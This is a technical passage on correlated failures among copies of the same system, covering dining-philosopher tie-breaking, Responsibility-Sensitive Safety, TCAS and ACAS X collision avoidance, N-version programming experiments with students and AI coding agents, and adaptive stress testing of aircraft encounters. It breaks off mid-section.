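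Randomness can make an endless tie vanishingly unlikely, but it can't guarantee that the tie ends within a fixed time. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* explains why: if all the coin tosses are fixed in advance, the result is a deterministic program, which has to fail. In Lehmann and Rabin's solution to the dining philosophers problem, each philosopher picks a side at random, waits for that chopstick and takes it. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher eats. If it isn't, the philosopher puts the first one back and picks a side again.

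Lehmann and Rabin prove that, with probability one, the philosophers never get stuck for good. This holds even if an adversary decides who moves next and knows all past coin tosses, though not future ones. But this simple algorithm can let one philosopher go hungry while the others eat, like a junction where traffic keeps moving but one car never gets its turn. Preventing that takes a more elaborate version.

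### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A stronger kind of theory starts from a full set of rules and proves that nobody collides while everyone obeys them. The best-known example for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. They claim that RSS guarantees this, but for a single car that obeys among people who don't, they claim only that it will never cause a collision.

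The rules are close to what a driving instructor would say. Keep a safe distance from the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another. RSS turns them into formulas. For one car behind another, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time, during which it may accelerate at up to a. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car may brake at up to B. The formula adds the distance the rear car covers before braking to its braking distance, then subtracts the front car's braking distance.

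If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of one second and rates of a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The proof covers a whole queue of cars. If a gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must brake, and the formula already allows for the worst the front car can do in the meantime. A front car may also brake for the car ahead of it, at a rate of up to B, so the same argument applies to the next pair, and so on down the queue.

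The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- every car stays within the assumed limits on braking and acceleration;
- every car responds within the assumed time;
- every car measures distances and speeds correctly;
- the traffic is in a safe arrangement to begin with;
- everyone obeys the rules.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast objected in 2019 that slopes, bends and slippery surfaces change how hard a car can brake. If the rear car in the example manages only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, it needs another 20 metres. Assuming the worst road everywhere would make the gaps impractically long, and in some conditions no gap gives a guarantee. The three, including Weast, who worked for Mobileye's owner Intel, also proposed using different limits for different conditions. The car then has to recognise the conditions correctly, so part of the problem becomes one of sensing.

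Sensors are still a problem for RSS, because a car cannot keep a safe distance from something it hasn't detected. Mobileye addresses this by building separate sensing systems, for example one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and laser scanners. If they fail almost independently, both will rarely miss the same object, and engineers can test each system in far fewer hours than they would need to test the combination. The plan is reasonable, but "almost independently" is an empirical claim, and experience with separately written software gives some reason to doubt it.

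Another objection is that not causing a collision is more a legal notion than a safety one. A passenger cares whether the car crashes, whoever is to blame. The rule that a car must avoid a collision when it safely can partly addresses this, but it doesn't guarantee that the car won't crash when others misbehave.

The assumption that everyone obeys is more plausible than usual for a fleet of copies, at least when its cars meet each other. The cars could also keep shorter gaps if the one in front were known to brake exactly like the one behind. If both cars in the example always braked at 8 metres per second squared, about 26 metres would be enough. That gap would be dangerous behind any car that can stop more quickly, and it is safe only if both cars have the same grip at the same moment.

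RSS does not guarantee that cars make progress. Cars that always give right of way and never take it are safe, but they may wait at a junction indefinitely. A small disturbance can also grow into a traffic jam while every gap stays safe. A fleet could therefore meet all the proof's conditions and still suffer from ties and amplification.

### Proofs about aircraft that both obey

Proofs for TCAS and ACAS X have the same form. Each covers a set of encounters and a range of pilot responses, and shows that the aircraft stay far enough apart in every combination. The calculation for Überlingen, in which both aircraft's movements add to their separation if both crews obey, is a proof of this kind for a single encounter. It was correct, but it didn't apply that night because both aircraft descended and their movements cancelled out.

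In the late 1990s, Livadas, Lygeros and Lynch proved much more general results. They combined the continuous motion of the aircraft and the step-by-step decisions of TCAS in one mathematical model, then derived conditions that are enough to keep two aircraft apart, including conditions on how crews respond to the advisories.

In 2015, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues published a computer-checked proof for ACAS X that identifies the positions and speeds from which an advisory is safe if the pilot responds within set limits. They checked the advisories of a development version of ACAS X against these conditions and found some that did not meet them. However, their model keeps the other aircraft at a constant vertical speed, so it does not describe two copies that react to each other.

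Kouskoulas and colleagues came closer to that case in 2017 with a method that handles coordinated advisories, aircraft that turn or accelerate unpredictably, and encounters with more than two aircraft. They applied it to the final version of ACAS X and reported results for coordinated encounters in part of the system's range of situations.

These analyses cover infinitely many pilot responses within the limits, while simulation covers only a sample. But a crew that does the opposite of its advisory is outside the limits, and a proof that assumes crews obey can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Each proof also has to simplify something, such as errors in the reported altitude, lost coordination messages or a third aircraft.

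A list of assumptions can still guide a stress test. Each assumption suggests a disturbance to try, such as a slower response, a response in the wrong direction, a missing message or a wrong altitude. The test can then search for the smallest violation that causes a collision.

### How shared errors add up

In most encounters between two aircraft, if one crew or computer misses the danger, the other can still avoid the collision. How much this backup reduces the risk depends on how often both fail at once.

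If failures were independent, two systems that each fail once in 200 encounters would fail together once in 40,000. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why this estimate is too optimistic even for programs written by separate teams. Some situations are harder than others, and the programs tend to fail in the same hard ones. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how people contribute to this. Teams work from the same specification, which is never complete, and people with similar training tend to misread it in the same way.

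The model uses one quantity, θ(x), which is the proportion of all independently written programs that fail in situation x. Write E for the average over situations, counting each as often as it occurs, and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs between situations. Then

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(two programs both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here θ is the probability that a program fails in a given situation. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability (E[θ])². In this model the probability is E[θ²], which is higher by the variance of θ whenever some situations are harder than others.

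Suppose 1% of situations defeat half of all programs and the rest defeat none. Each program then fails in 1% × 1/2 = 0.5% of situations. Two separately written programs fail together in 1% × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25% of situations. If their failures were independent, they would fail together in only 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%, a hundred times less often. When one program fails, the situation must be one of the hard 1%, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too. Two identical deterministic copies given the same input fail together whenever either fails, which is in 0.5% of situations.

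In this example, a majority vote among three separately written programs doesn't help, because in a hard situation at least two of the three fail with probability 3 × 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, the same as for one program. Diversity is most useful against errors that few programs make. If 5% of situations were hard and a tenth of all programs failed in each, a program would still fail 0.5% of the time on average, but the vote would fail only 0.14% of the time.

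### Copies in an encounter see mirrored inputs

The model assumes that both programs receive the same input. Copies on a computer in a control room might, but copies in an encounter generally do not. If one aircraft is 100 feet higher, it has traffic below it and the other has traffic above. When their paths cross, one has traffic on its left and the other on its right. When one overtakes the other, the faster aircraft has traffic ahead and the slower one has traffic behind. The two views are the same only in a level head-on meeting.

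Let x be the view from one aircraft, m(x) the matching view from the other, and F now the set of views in which the policy makes a mistake. Both copies fail only when x and m(x) are both in F. If the policy fails in 0.5% of views and both aircraft are equally likely to have hard views, the probability of a joint failure can be anything from zero to 0.5%.

Suppose a policy often overlooks aircraft that approach from the left. In a crossing encounter, one copy may overlook the other, but the other has traffic on its right and reacts. The two copies are therefore less likely to both fail than two independent programs would be. If the policy instead overlooks aircraft dead ahead, both copies fail in every head-on encounter, so neither can serve as a backup for the other.

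The opposite holds when one mistake is enough to cause a collision, as when an aircraft turns into the path of another that is flying safely. An encounter is then dangerous if either aircraft's view is in F, so two copies can produce up to twice as many dangerous encounters as one.

Each copy has its own sensors, so noise makes the copies' actions less correlated. But noise does little to stop them from sharing a mistake that the policy makes over a wide range of views. When testers find a view on which the policy fails, they should therefore also test the mirrored view and small variations of both.

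Ties fall outside the model altogether, because it treats each program's action as right or wrong on its own.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of the independence assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar points and checks 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the program with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted.

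Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. In 1,255 cases, however, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

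Their counts also allow a comparison with identical copies. The average program failed 702 times per million cases, and two copies of it would have failed together just as often because they would have received the same input. The figures for the average pair of separately written programs are calculated from the number of cases in which two, three or more programs failed. The worked example also uses joint failures per million cases.

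| Pair | Worked example | Knight and Leveson's programs |
|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 25 | about 0.4 |
| Two separately written programs | 2,500 | about 13 |
| Two identical copies, same input | 5,000 | 702 |

The real experiment agrees with the model in direction, but it showed a much larger benefit from diversity than the worked example does. Programs written by separate authors failed together about 50 times less often than copies, but still about 35 times more often than independence predicts. The worked example is an extreme case, in which half of all programs fail on every hard input.

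Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. Programs written far apart also failed on the same cases. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a single program from Irvine failed on every one of those cases.

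Programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes a difference only in borderline cases with limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

Knight and Leveson studied one small problem, and they concluded only that using several programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique objected, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misrepresented the work. The experiment establishes that the failures overlapped, but not why. Besides varying difficulty, Knight and Leveson suggested another explanation: unusual mistakes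 may be easier to catch in testing, leaving the common ones.

An experiment like this one cannot settle the question for very reliable systems. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify an assumption of independence at the failure rates aviation requires. No practical test runs long enough to check that a pair fails together only once in a billion hours.

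### The same test with AI systems

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric shortcut. The specification asks for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous when the points are nearly in line.

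Changing the language or the agent system often did not change which cases failed. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had at least one failure, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and Ron and colleagues present this as strong support for the technique. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173, and the improvement from voting looks more modest.

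These were different programs written by different models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) comes closer to testing copies of one policy. It ran two instances of the same mid-sized language model on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One instance worked on the task and passed its result to the other, and ordinary code, not another model, checked whether each had followed the rules.

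One instance failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the other on 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Both failed on 90% of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one failed.

Part of this correlation could arise because the second instance read the first one's output. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested arrangements in which the instances worked separately on the same task, and still found strong correlation. So the correlation does not depend on one instance passing its errors to the other, although they can't say how much this adds to the correlation in the main experiment.

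Replacing the second instance with a model from a different vendor reduced the overlap but left most of it in place. The two models failed together on 33.1% of tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. Using a different model from the same vendor also reduced the correlation, and changing the vendor as well brought no consistent further benefit. This fits the Eckhardt–Lee model well. The tasks came from six generators, and if one or two of these mostly produce tasks that mid-sized models cannot do, any two such models will fail on them together.

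The study is limited because it is a preprint, its main experiment uses mid-sized models with high failure rates, and a replacement model differs in ability as well as in origin. In a smaller comparison, a much stronger model from another vendor went first, and failures became rare but were still strongly associated.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs from one model tend to fail on the same inputs. This holds for stronger models too, even though their failures overlap less with those of other models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That number may overstate the models' shared weakness, because an error in a reference answer could also make every model appear wrong. Coming from different vendors is weak evidence that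 models fail independently, likely because vendors train on overlapping public data and some models derive from a common base (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026).

A simple model by Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, shows what this does to redundancy. With probability ρ a group of agents all succeed or all fail together, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. If each agent fails with probability p, two fail together with probability

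ρp + (1 − ρ)p²

The figures for two instances of one model, with p at about 38%, give a ρ of roughly 0.92. At that value, even a majority vote among an unlimited number of copies would fail on about 35% of tasks, compared with 38% for one copy. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data, and a single ρ is a crude description of any real group, but these limitations seem unlikely to explain an effect this large.

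Random choice breaks ties well but is little help here. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two instances rarely give identical answers, but they still fail on the same tasks. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents write code, screen job applicants and review scientific papers. Running the teams again with different random seeds varied the details but did not make the agents' judgements more diverse, and mixing different models did not help either. The agents also discussed their work, and their opinions converged over several rounds.

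A coin toss helps when both options are acceptable and the copies only need to choose different ones. It doesn't help if the copies have misunderstood the situation, because they will toss between the wrong options.

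## Random simulation of encounters between equipped aircraft

To estimate how often TCAS fails, engineers need many more close encounters than accident files contain, including ordinary ones in which the system works. They generate these encounters by sampling at random from a statistical model of real traffic.

### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

An encounter model is a probability model of how aircraft move when they are close together. The best-known TCAS figures come from a model by Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre that works for the FAA. According to *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), the laboratory built the model from nine months of radar recordings from across the United States, covering about 24 million flight hours. A filter for pairs of aircraft that TCAS ought to keep apart found 393,077 encounters, one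 for every 61 flight hours.

The model describes each encounter with 16 variables, such as altitude band, speeds, climb rates, turn rates and the distance between the aircraft at their closest. Some variables depend on others (aircraft at high altitude fly faster, for example), so sampling each one separately would produce unrealistic encounters. The engineers therefore fitted Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows link each variable to those it depends on, with a table of probabilities for each variable. One network supplies the starting conditions, and another supplies the second-by-second changes in speed, turn rate and climb rate.

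A program creates each encounter by drawing the starting conditions and then moving both aircraft forward second by second for about a minute. The flights are invented, but their mixture resembles recorded traffic. Alerts are rare, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11 A1 Contextual Note*, and sampled encounters can be used in place of several years of radar data.

The program then flies the same encounter with no TCAS, with one aircraft equipped, and with both. It counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, by the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite. The usual measure of a system is its risk ratio:

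risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision, system fitted) / P(near mid-air collision, no system)

A ratio of 10% means that the system removes nine tenths of the risk.

Plain random drawing is wasteful here. Without TCAS, about 3 encounters in 1,000 end in a near mid-air collision. Among 500,000 encounters drawn directly, that makes roughly 1,550, but only about 25 would remain with TCAS on both aircraft, and chance alone would move a count of 25 up or down by about five. Espindle and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight. If the model produces encounter x with probability p(x) and the tester draws it with probability q(x), then

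P(near mid-air collision) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the drawn encounters that end in one

An encounter drawn ten times too often counts as a tenth of an encounter.

### Does 62 equal 8 times 8?

The table gives the risk ratios for TCAS version 7.0, the version in use at Überlingen. The European column comes from an older model, fitted to radar data from southern England and France.

| Situation | US model | European model |
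|---|---|---|
| One aircraft has TCAS, the other only a transponder | 12.46% | 23.1% |
| Both have TCAS, one crew ignores its advisories | 9.85% | 23.1% |
| Both have TCAS, both crews respond | 1.61% | 2.0% |
| First row multiplied by itself | 1.55% | 5.3% |

In the US model, TCAS on one aircraft cuts the risk about 8-fold, and TCAS on both cuts it about 62-fold if both crews respond.

When both aircraft are equipped, they move at once, in opposite directions, and their movements add up, so the second unit is not a spare that takes over when the first one fails. The simulated failure rate of 1.61% is therefore not evidence that the units fail independently, even though it is close to the 1.55% expected if each failed in 12.46% of dangerous encounters and their failures were unrelated.

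Of 10,000 encounters that would end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS, one unit working alone leaves 1,246 unresolved. If the two units failed independently, there would be about 155 encounters in which neither aircraft's manoeuvre was enough by itself. Suppose instead that their failures are strongly related and there are 500 such encounters. If the two manoeuvres together are enough in 339 of those, 161 remain, which is again 1.61% of the total. Strongly related failures, combined with a benefit from both aircraft moving apart, can therefore give about the same ratio as independent failures without that benefit.

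The ratios also include near mid-air collisions that TCAS causes. Of the 1.61%, 0.31 percentage points come from encounters that would have ended safely without TCAS. Multiplying two failure rates does not account for these cases.

Whether the independence calculation matches the simulation depends on the traffic. In the European column, the calculation gives 5.3% and the simulation gives 2.0%. The software is the same, but 35% to 55% of aircraft in the European model fly level, compared with 60% to 75% in the US model. TCAS estimates the altitude of a climbing or descending aircraft less accurately than that of a level one. In the US model, the risk ratio with one aircraft equipped is 10.81% when the other flies level and 16.10% when it doesn't.

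Even within the US model, the match with independence depends on which row one squares. An aircraft whose crew ignores TCAS contributes nothing to avoiding a collision, just like an aircraft without TCAS. Squaring the 9.85% in the row for the crew that ignores TCAS gives 0.97%, and two responding aircraft do worse than that. The two rows probably differ in part because the aircraft without TCAS reported its altitude in steps of 100 feet instead of 25.

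A direct test would simulate every encounter four times: with neither aircraft equipped, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The tester could then list the encounters in which each unit fails alone and count how many are on both lists. That overlap can't be worked out from the total number of failures in the whole sample.

### What the simulation assumes about crews

The simulated crews either respond to an advisory exactly as TCAS expects or ignore it. A crew that ignores its advisory follows the flight path the model generated for it, which sometimes happens to go against the advisory. The simulation does not include crews that deliberately fly against an advisory because a controller told them to.

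The crews' reactions matter a great deal to the 62-fold figure. Suppose each crew ignores 10% of advisories, independently of the other crew and of how dangerous the encounter is. Both respond in 81% of encounters, one does in 18%, and neither does in 1%. When neither responds, TCAS might as well not be there, so

0.81 × 1.61% + 0.18 × 9.85% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 4.1%

The reduction is now about 25-fold. It is smaller if some situations lead both crews to ignore their advisories, for instance because both can see the other aircraft and judge it harmless. If neither crew responds in 5% of encounters and exactly one responds in 10%, each crew still ignores 10% of its advisories, but the risk ratio rises to about 7.4% and the reduction falls to 14-fold.

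The response rates in this calculation are invented, but Londner and Moss describe the same problem in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*. They warn that simulations that use the same response rate for every encounter can underestimate the risk where crews are unlikely to respond. They used radar recordings of real advisories to build a model in which the chance of a response depends on the encounter.

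### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The TCAS designers wrote rules and then simulated them. The ACAS X engineers built a probability model of the encounter into the design and computed the best advisory for each situation in advance.

A situation, or state, consists of five numbers in the version for airliners: the difference in altitude, the climb rates of both aircraft, the current advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The cost of advisory a in state s is

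Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate cost, which is large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities, assuming that the software will pick the lowest-cost advisory a′ from there. At the moment of closest approach there is no next state, so the costs are known, and the computation works backwards from that point one step at a time. This method, called dynamic programming, produces the cost table.

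Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a new advisory carries a penalty of 10. If the probability of a collision is 5% after waiting and 1% after climbing, the expected penalty is 50 for waiting and 10 + 10 = 20 for climbing, so the software advises a climb. If the probability after waiting is 1.5% and the probability after climbing is still 1%, waiting has an expected penalty of 15, and the software issues no advisory. In flight, the sensors leave some doubt about the true state, so ACAS X averages the penalties over a set of likely states and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

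The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) assume that the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, with an average of zero, and never reacts to the first aircraft. This is the assumption that matters most for copies, because in reality the other aircraft may be using the same table.

The table is computed against a drifting aircraft because the best advisory against a copy depends on what the copy will do, which depends on the table still being computed. The table would also have to hold the other aircraft's advisory, which would make it several times larger. A policy computed against a drifting aircraft also does not rely on the other aircraft cooperating. If the other aircraft descends when it should climb, its climb rate changes, and the software looks up different costs a second later.

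Katz and colleagues explain that when two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it is better to delay the advisory until it becomes clear which one will end up higher. Because of the assumption, two copies flying steadily would both wait for one of them to drift up or down, though nothing would cause either to do so. Waiting becomes less favourable as time runs out, so both eventually manoeuvre, but later than they could have.

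### Coordination as an added cost

ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS, and its software turns them into costs during the flight. If a message rules out climbing, the software adds a very large number to the cost of every climbing advisory, which leaves a descent or a level-off with the lowest cost. If a climb originally had a cost of 20 and a descent 25, obeying the message raises the cost by only 5.

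This restores some of the reliance on the partner that the table leaves out. An aircraft that has received a "do not climb" message will avoid climbing even if its own table now favours a climb, because the other aircraft is expected to go up. If the other crew does not comply, the first aircraft's safety depends on the rules for lifting the restriction.

Katz and colleagues describe a horizontal version for drones that adds a second table, computed by the same kind of optimisation, in which the choices are messages instead of manoeuvres. One drone looks up its own turn first and then the best message to send.

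All of this requires a working link between the aircraft. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) reports no known coordination failures in TCAS operation. An aircraft repeats its message every second and, if necessary, 6 to 12 times within a tenth of a second. Most light aircraft lack the equipment for this, and their planned substitute, which relies on the positions that aircraft broadcast, is less reliable.

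### More than two aircraft

Lincoln Laboratory's radar data also contain encounters in which one aircraft had to avoid two or more others at nearly the same time. Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith counted 3,803 of them in *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (2009). That was about one for every hundred ordinary encounters, more than they had expected. Over 95% involved three aircraft, and one involved seven.

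There were too few cases to support a full three-aircraft model, so Billingsley and colleagues sampled an ordinary two-aircraft encounter and then sampled a third aircraft to fit the first one's path. Of a million such encounters, 253,720 activated the part of TCAS that handles several threats. In these, the risk ratio was 13.33%. It would have been 2.72% if TCAS could have handled each threat separately, which is physically impossible, and 71.77% if it had responded to only one.

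In one example, TCAS advises a descent that avoids the first intruder. A third aircraft then appears below, and TCAS advises the crew neither to climb nor to descend, but too late to avoid it. TCAS caused about five times as many near mid-air collisions in encounters with a third aircraft as in the same encounters without it.

Only one of the three aircraft carried TCAS in these simulations. Billingsley and colleagues chose this arrangement because it was the most common in their data. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how three copies of TCAS would interact.

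ACAS X deals with several intruders by what engineers call a max-min rule. For each advisory it looks up the cost against each intruder separately, keeps only the worst of these costs, and picks the advisory whose worst cost is lowest. (The name comes from stating the rule in terms of benefits, where the software maximises the minimum.) With one aircraft above and one below, the costs might be:

| Advisory | Against the aircraft above | Against the aircraft below | Worst |
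|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 90 | 5 | 90 |
| Descend | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Level off | 30 | 25 | 30 |

The max-min rule picks the level-off. Unlike a sum of costs, it never accepts a serious danger from one aircraft in exchange for small gains against several others. But each column is still calculated as if the other intruder were absent and its own intruder were drifting. If all three aircraft run ACAS X, the outer two are also reacting, possibly to additional traffic.

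### TCAS against ACAS X, and fleets that carry both

The airliner version of ACAS X, ACAS Xa, has been tested in much larger simulations. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, which adds the system to the international standards, says ACAS Xa would make near mid-air collisions less likely, citing simulations of the kind used earlier for TCAS 7.1. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS 7.1 on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The encounters came from a model adapted from the American one and fitted to over 12 million hours of European radar data.

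Each recorded hour therefore corresponds to about 2,500 simulated hours. A sample this large removes nearly all the sampling error in the simulation, but it adds no information about kinds of encounter missing from the recordings.

Whether crews respond probably matters more than which system they use. In the US model, the risk ratio for two TCAS aircraft rises from 1.61% to 9.85% when one crew is unresponsive. Even if a new system halved both figures, a pair with one unresponsive crew would still have about three times the risk of a pair with two responsive crews using the old system.

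Encounters between aircraft with different collision avoidance systems will be common for years. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists both TCAS 7.1 and ACAS Xa among the systems mandated in Europe. Asmar and Kochenderfer, who helped develop ACAS X, simulated an early version against both TCAS and itself, with two and with three equipped aircraft, and concluded that it was safer than TCAS.

Espindle and colleagues give figures for a milder mixture, in which one aircraft has TCAS 7.0 and the other has 7.1. When both crews responded, the risk ratio was 1.60%, between the 1.61% for two 7.0 units and the 1.59% for two 7.1 units. With one unresponsive crew it was 9.69%, again between the figures for the two matched pairs. Mixing policies did no extra harm here, probably because both versions use the same messages with the same meaning. The language models that pulled over to opposite sides for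 an ambulance had no such shared messages.

### A fatal flaw in the average

Version 7.1 included new reversal logic meant for encounters like Überlingen, where the old logic had contributed to the collision. In the US model, the upgrade lowered the risk ratio with one unresponsive crew only from 9.85% to 9.61%, which gives little indication of that flaw. Even this small gain includes the effect of a second change, a simpler instruction to level off. In earlier simulations with the European model, the new reversal logic without that second change lowered the ratio from 23.1% to 20.2%, so the apparent size of the flaw also depends on the traffic.

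European engineers had found the flaw in modelling work in early 2000, more than two years before the collision. Simulation could reveal the flaw, but the average gave little indication of how urgent it was.

Espindle and colleagues compared the two versions encounter by encounter. They estimated that, with one unresponsive crew, version 7.1 would prevent 187 near mid-air collisions per billion flight hours, while about 6 would occur only with version 7.1. TCAS itself causes about a fifth of the remaining near mid-air collisions when both crews respond, and nearly half when one crew is unresponsive.

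Some failures are so rare that they barely affect any average. Random sampling almost never places two aircraft in exactly symmetric positions, so a fault in the tie-breaking rule would barely change the risk ratio. Most random runs end safely, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that it can take a very large number of runs to produce the sequence of chance events that leads to a failure.

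## How a failure search is set up when every aircraft runs the same system

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of drawing disturbances at random. A learning program picks the disturbances in a simulated encounter and uses the scores from past encounters to pick more dangerous ones in the next. Lee and colleagues applied it to ACAS X while the FAA was still developing the system. They simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, all carrying the same prototype.

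### The objective and the score

A path is the full sequence of disturbances in one simulated encounter, with one set of disturbances per second. Write x_t for the disturbances at second t, s_t for the state of the simulation at that moment, and p(x_t | s_t) for how likely those disturbances are in that state. Among all paths that end in a failure, the search looks for the one with the largest product

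p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × p(x_2 | s_2) × …

A failure here is a near mid-air collision between any two of the aircraft.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Finding just any failure would be of little use, because almost every system can fail by chance. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. Such a path always exists, and no driver could avoid the crash. Other search methods, known as falsification, look for the worst violation of a safety rule, however unlikely.

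The learning program adds up rewards along the path:

- at each second before the end, log p(x_t | s_t);
- at the end, if the path contains a failure, a fixed bonus R;
- at the end, if it does not, −d, where d is the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. With base-10 logarithms, two steps with probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 score −1 and −2. Their sum, −3, corresponds to 1 in 1,000.

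Suppose R is zero and the search has tried three paths:

| Path | Sum of log-probabilities | Ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots turn very sharply | −60 | failure | −60 |
| One pilot starts a gentle climb at a bad moment | −40 | failure | −40 |
| Both pilots fly normally | −25 | miss by 900 feet | −925 |

The gentle climb scores highest. But if the tester had measured the miss distance in nautical miles, the third path would lose only 0.15 points for missing and would score best, so the search would return an encounter without a failure. The tester has to choose the bonus and the units so that any path that ends in a failure scores higher than any path that doesn't. Koren and colleagues do this by subtracting a large fixed penalty from every path that ends without a failure.

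The program uses the miss distance to identify which safe paths came close to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first version of the method. That version gave every path without a failure a reward of minus infinity, so a miss by 200 feet scored no better than a miss by five miles.

The later version uses the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. This is only a rough guide to failure, because the zone that counts as a near mid-air collision extends 500 feet horizontally but only 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically have failed at a distance of 459 feet, while two aircraft passing one directly above the other at 150 feet have not. Once a path contains a failure, a more severe failure doesn't raise the score, so the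 search can improve the score only by finding a likelier path.

### How far the likelihood term keeps failures plausible

The probabilities come from Lincoln Laboratory's model of recorded traffic. A manoeuvre that pilots rarely make therefore carries a large penalty, and the search uses it only if no ordinary manoeuvre leads to a failure. This safeguard is useful but has several gaps.

The score does not cover the aircraft's starting positions and speeds. Lee and colleagues draw these once, from a distribution that makes a conflict likely, and keep them fixed throughout the search. In the three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft start evenly spaced on a circle and head for the centre, which they would reach after about 40 seconds. Real traffic is rarely arranged this way. The search returns the most likely failure from a given start, but the start itself may be very unlikely.

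The model can also give a manoeuvre the wrong probability because its simulated pilots do not react to traffic advisories. A real pilot who has just received an advisory is less likely to steer suddenly towards the other aircraft, so Lee and colleagues think failures of this sort are even rarer than the model predicts.

The product is a probability density, so its size depends partly on the units of measurement. It can rank paths from the same start, but it isn't the chance of an accident per flight.

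Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each failure path separately. If the most likely path has a probability of 1 in a million and a thousand others each have a probability of 1 in ten million, the others together are a hundred times as likely as the one the search finds. The bound also holds only if the search has found the true maximum.

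### Seeds instead of a visible state

The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program. It keeps a memory from one second to the next, which a tester can neither read nor set. Most learning methods need the simulation's state to return to a promising moment and try something else from there.

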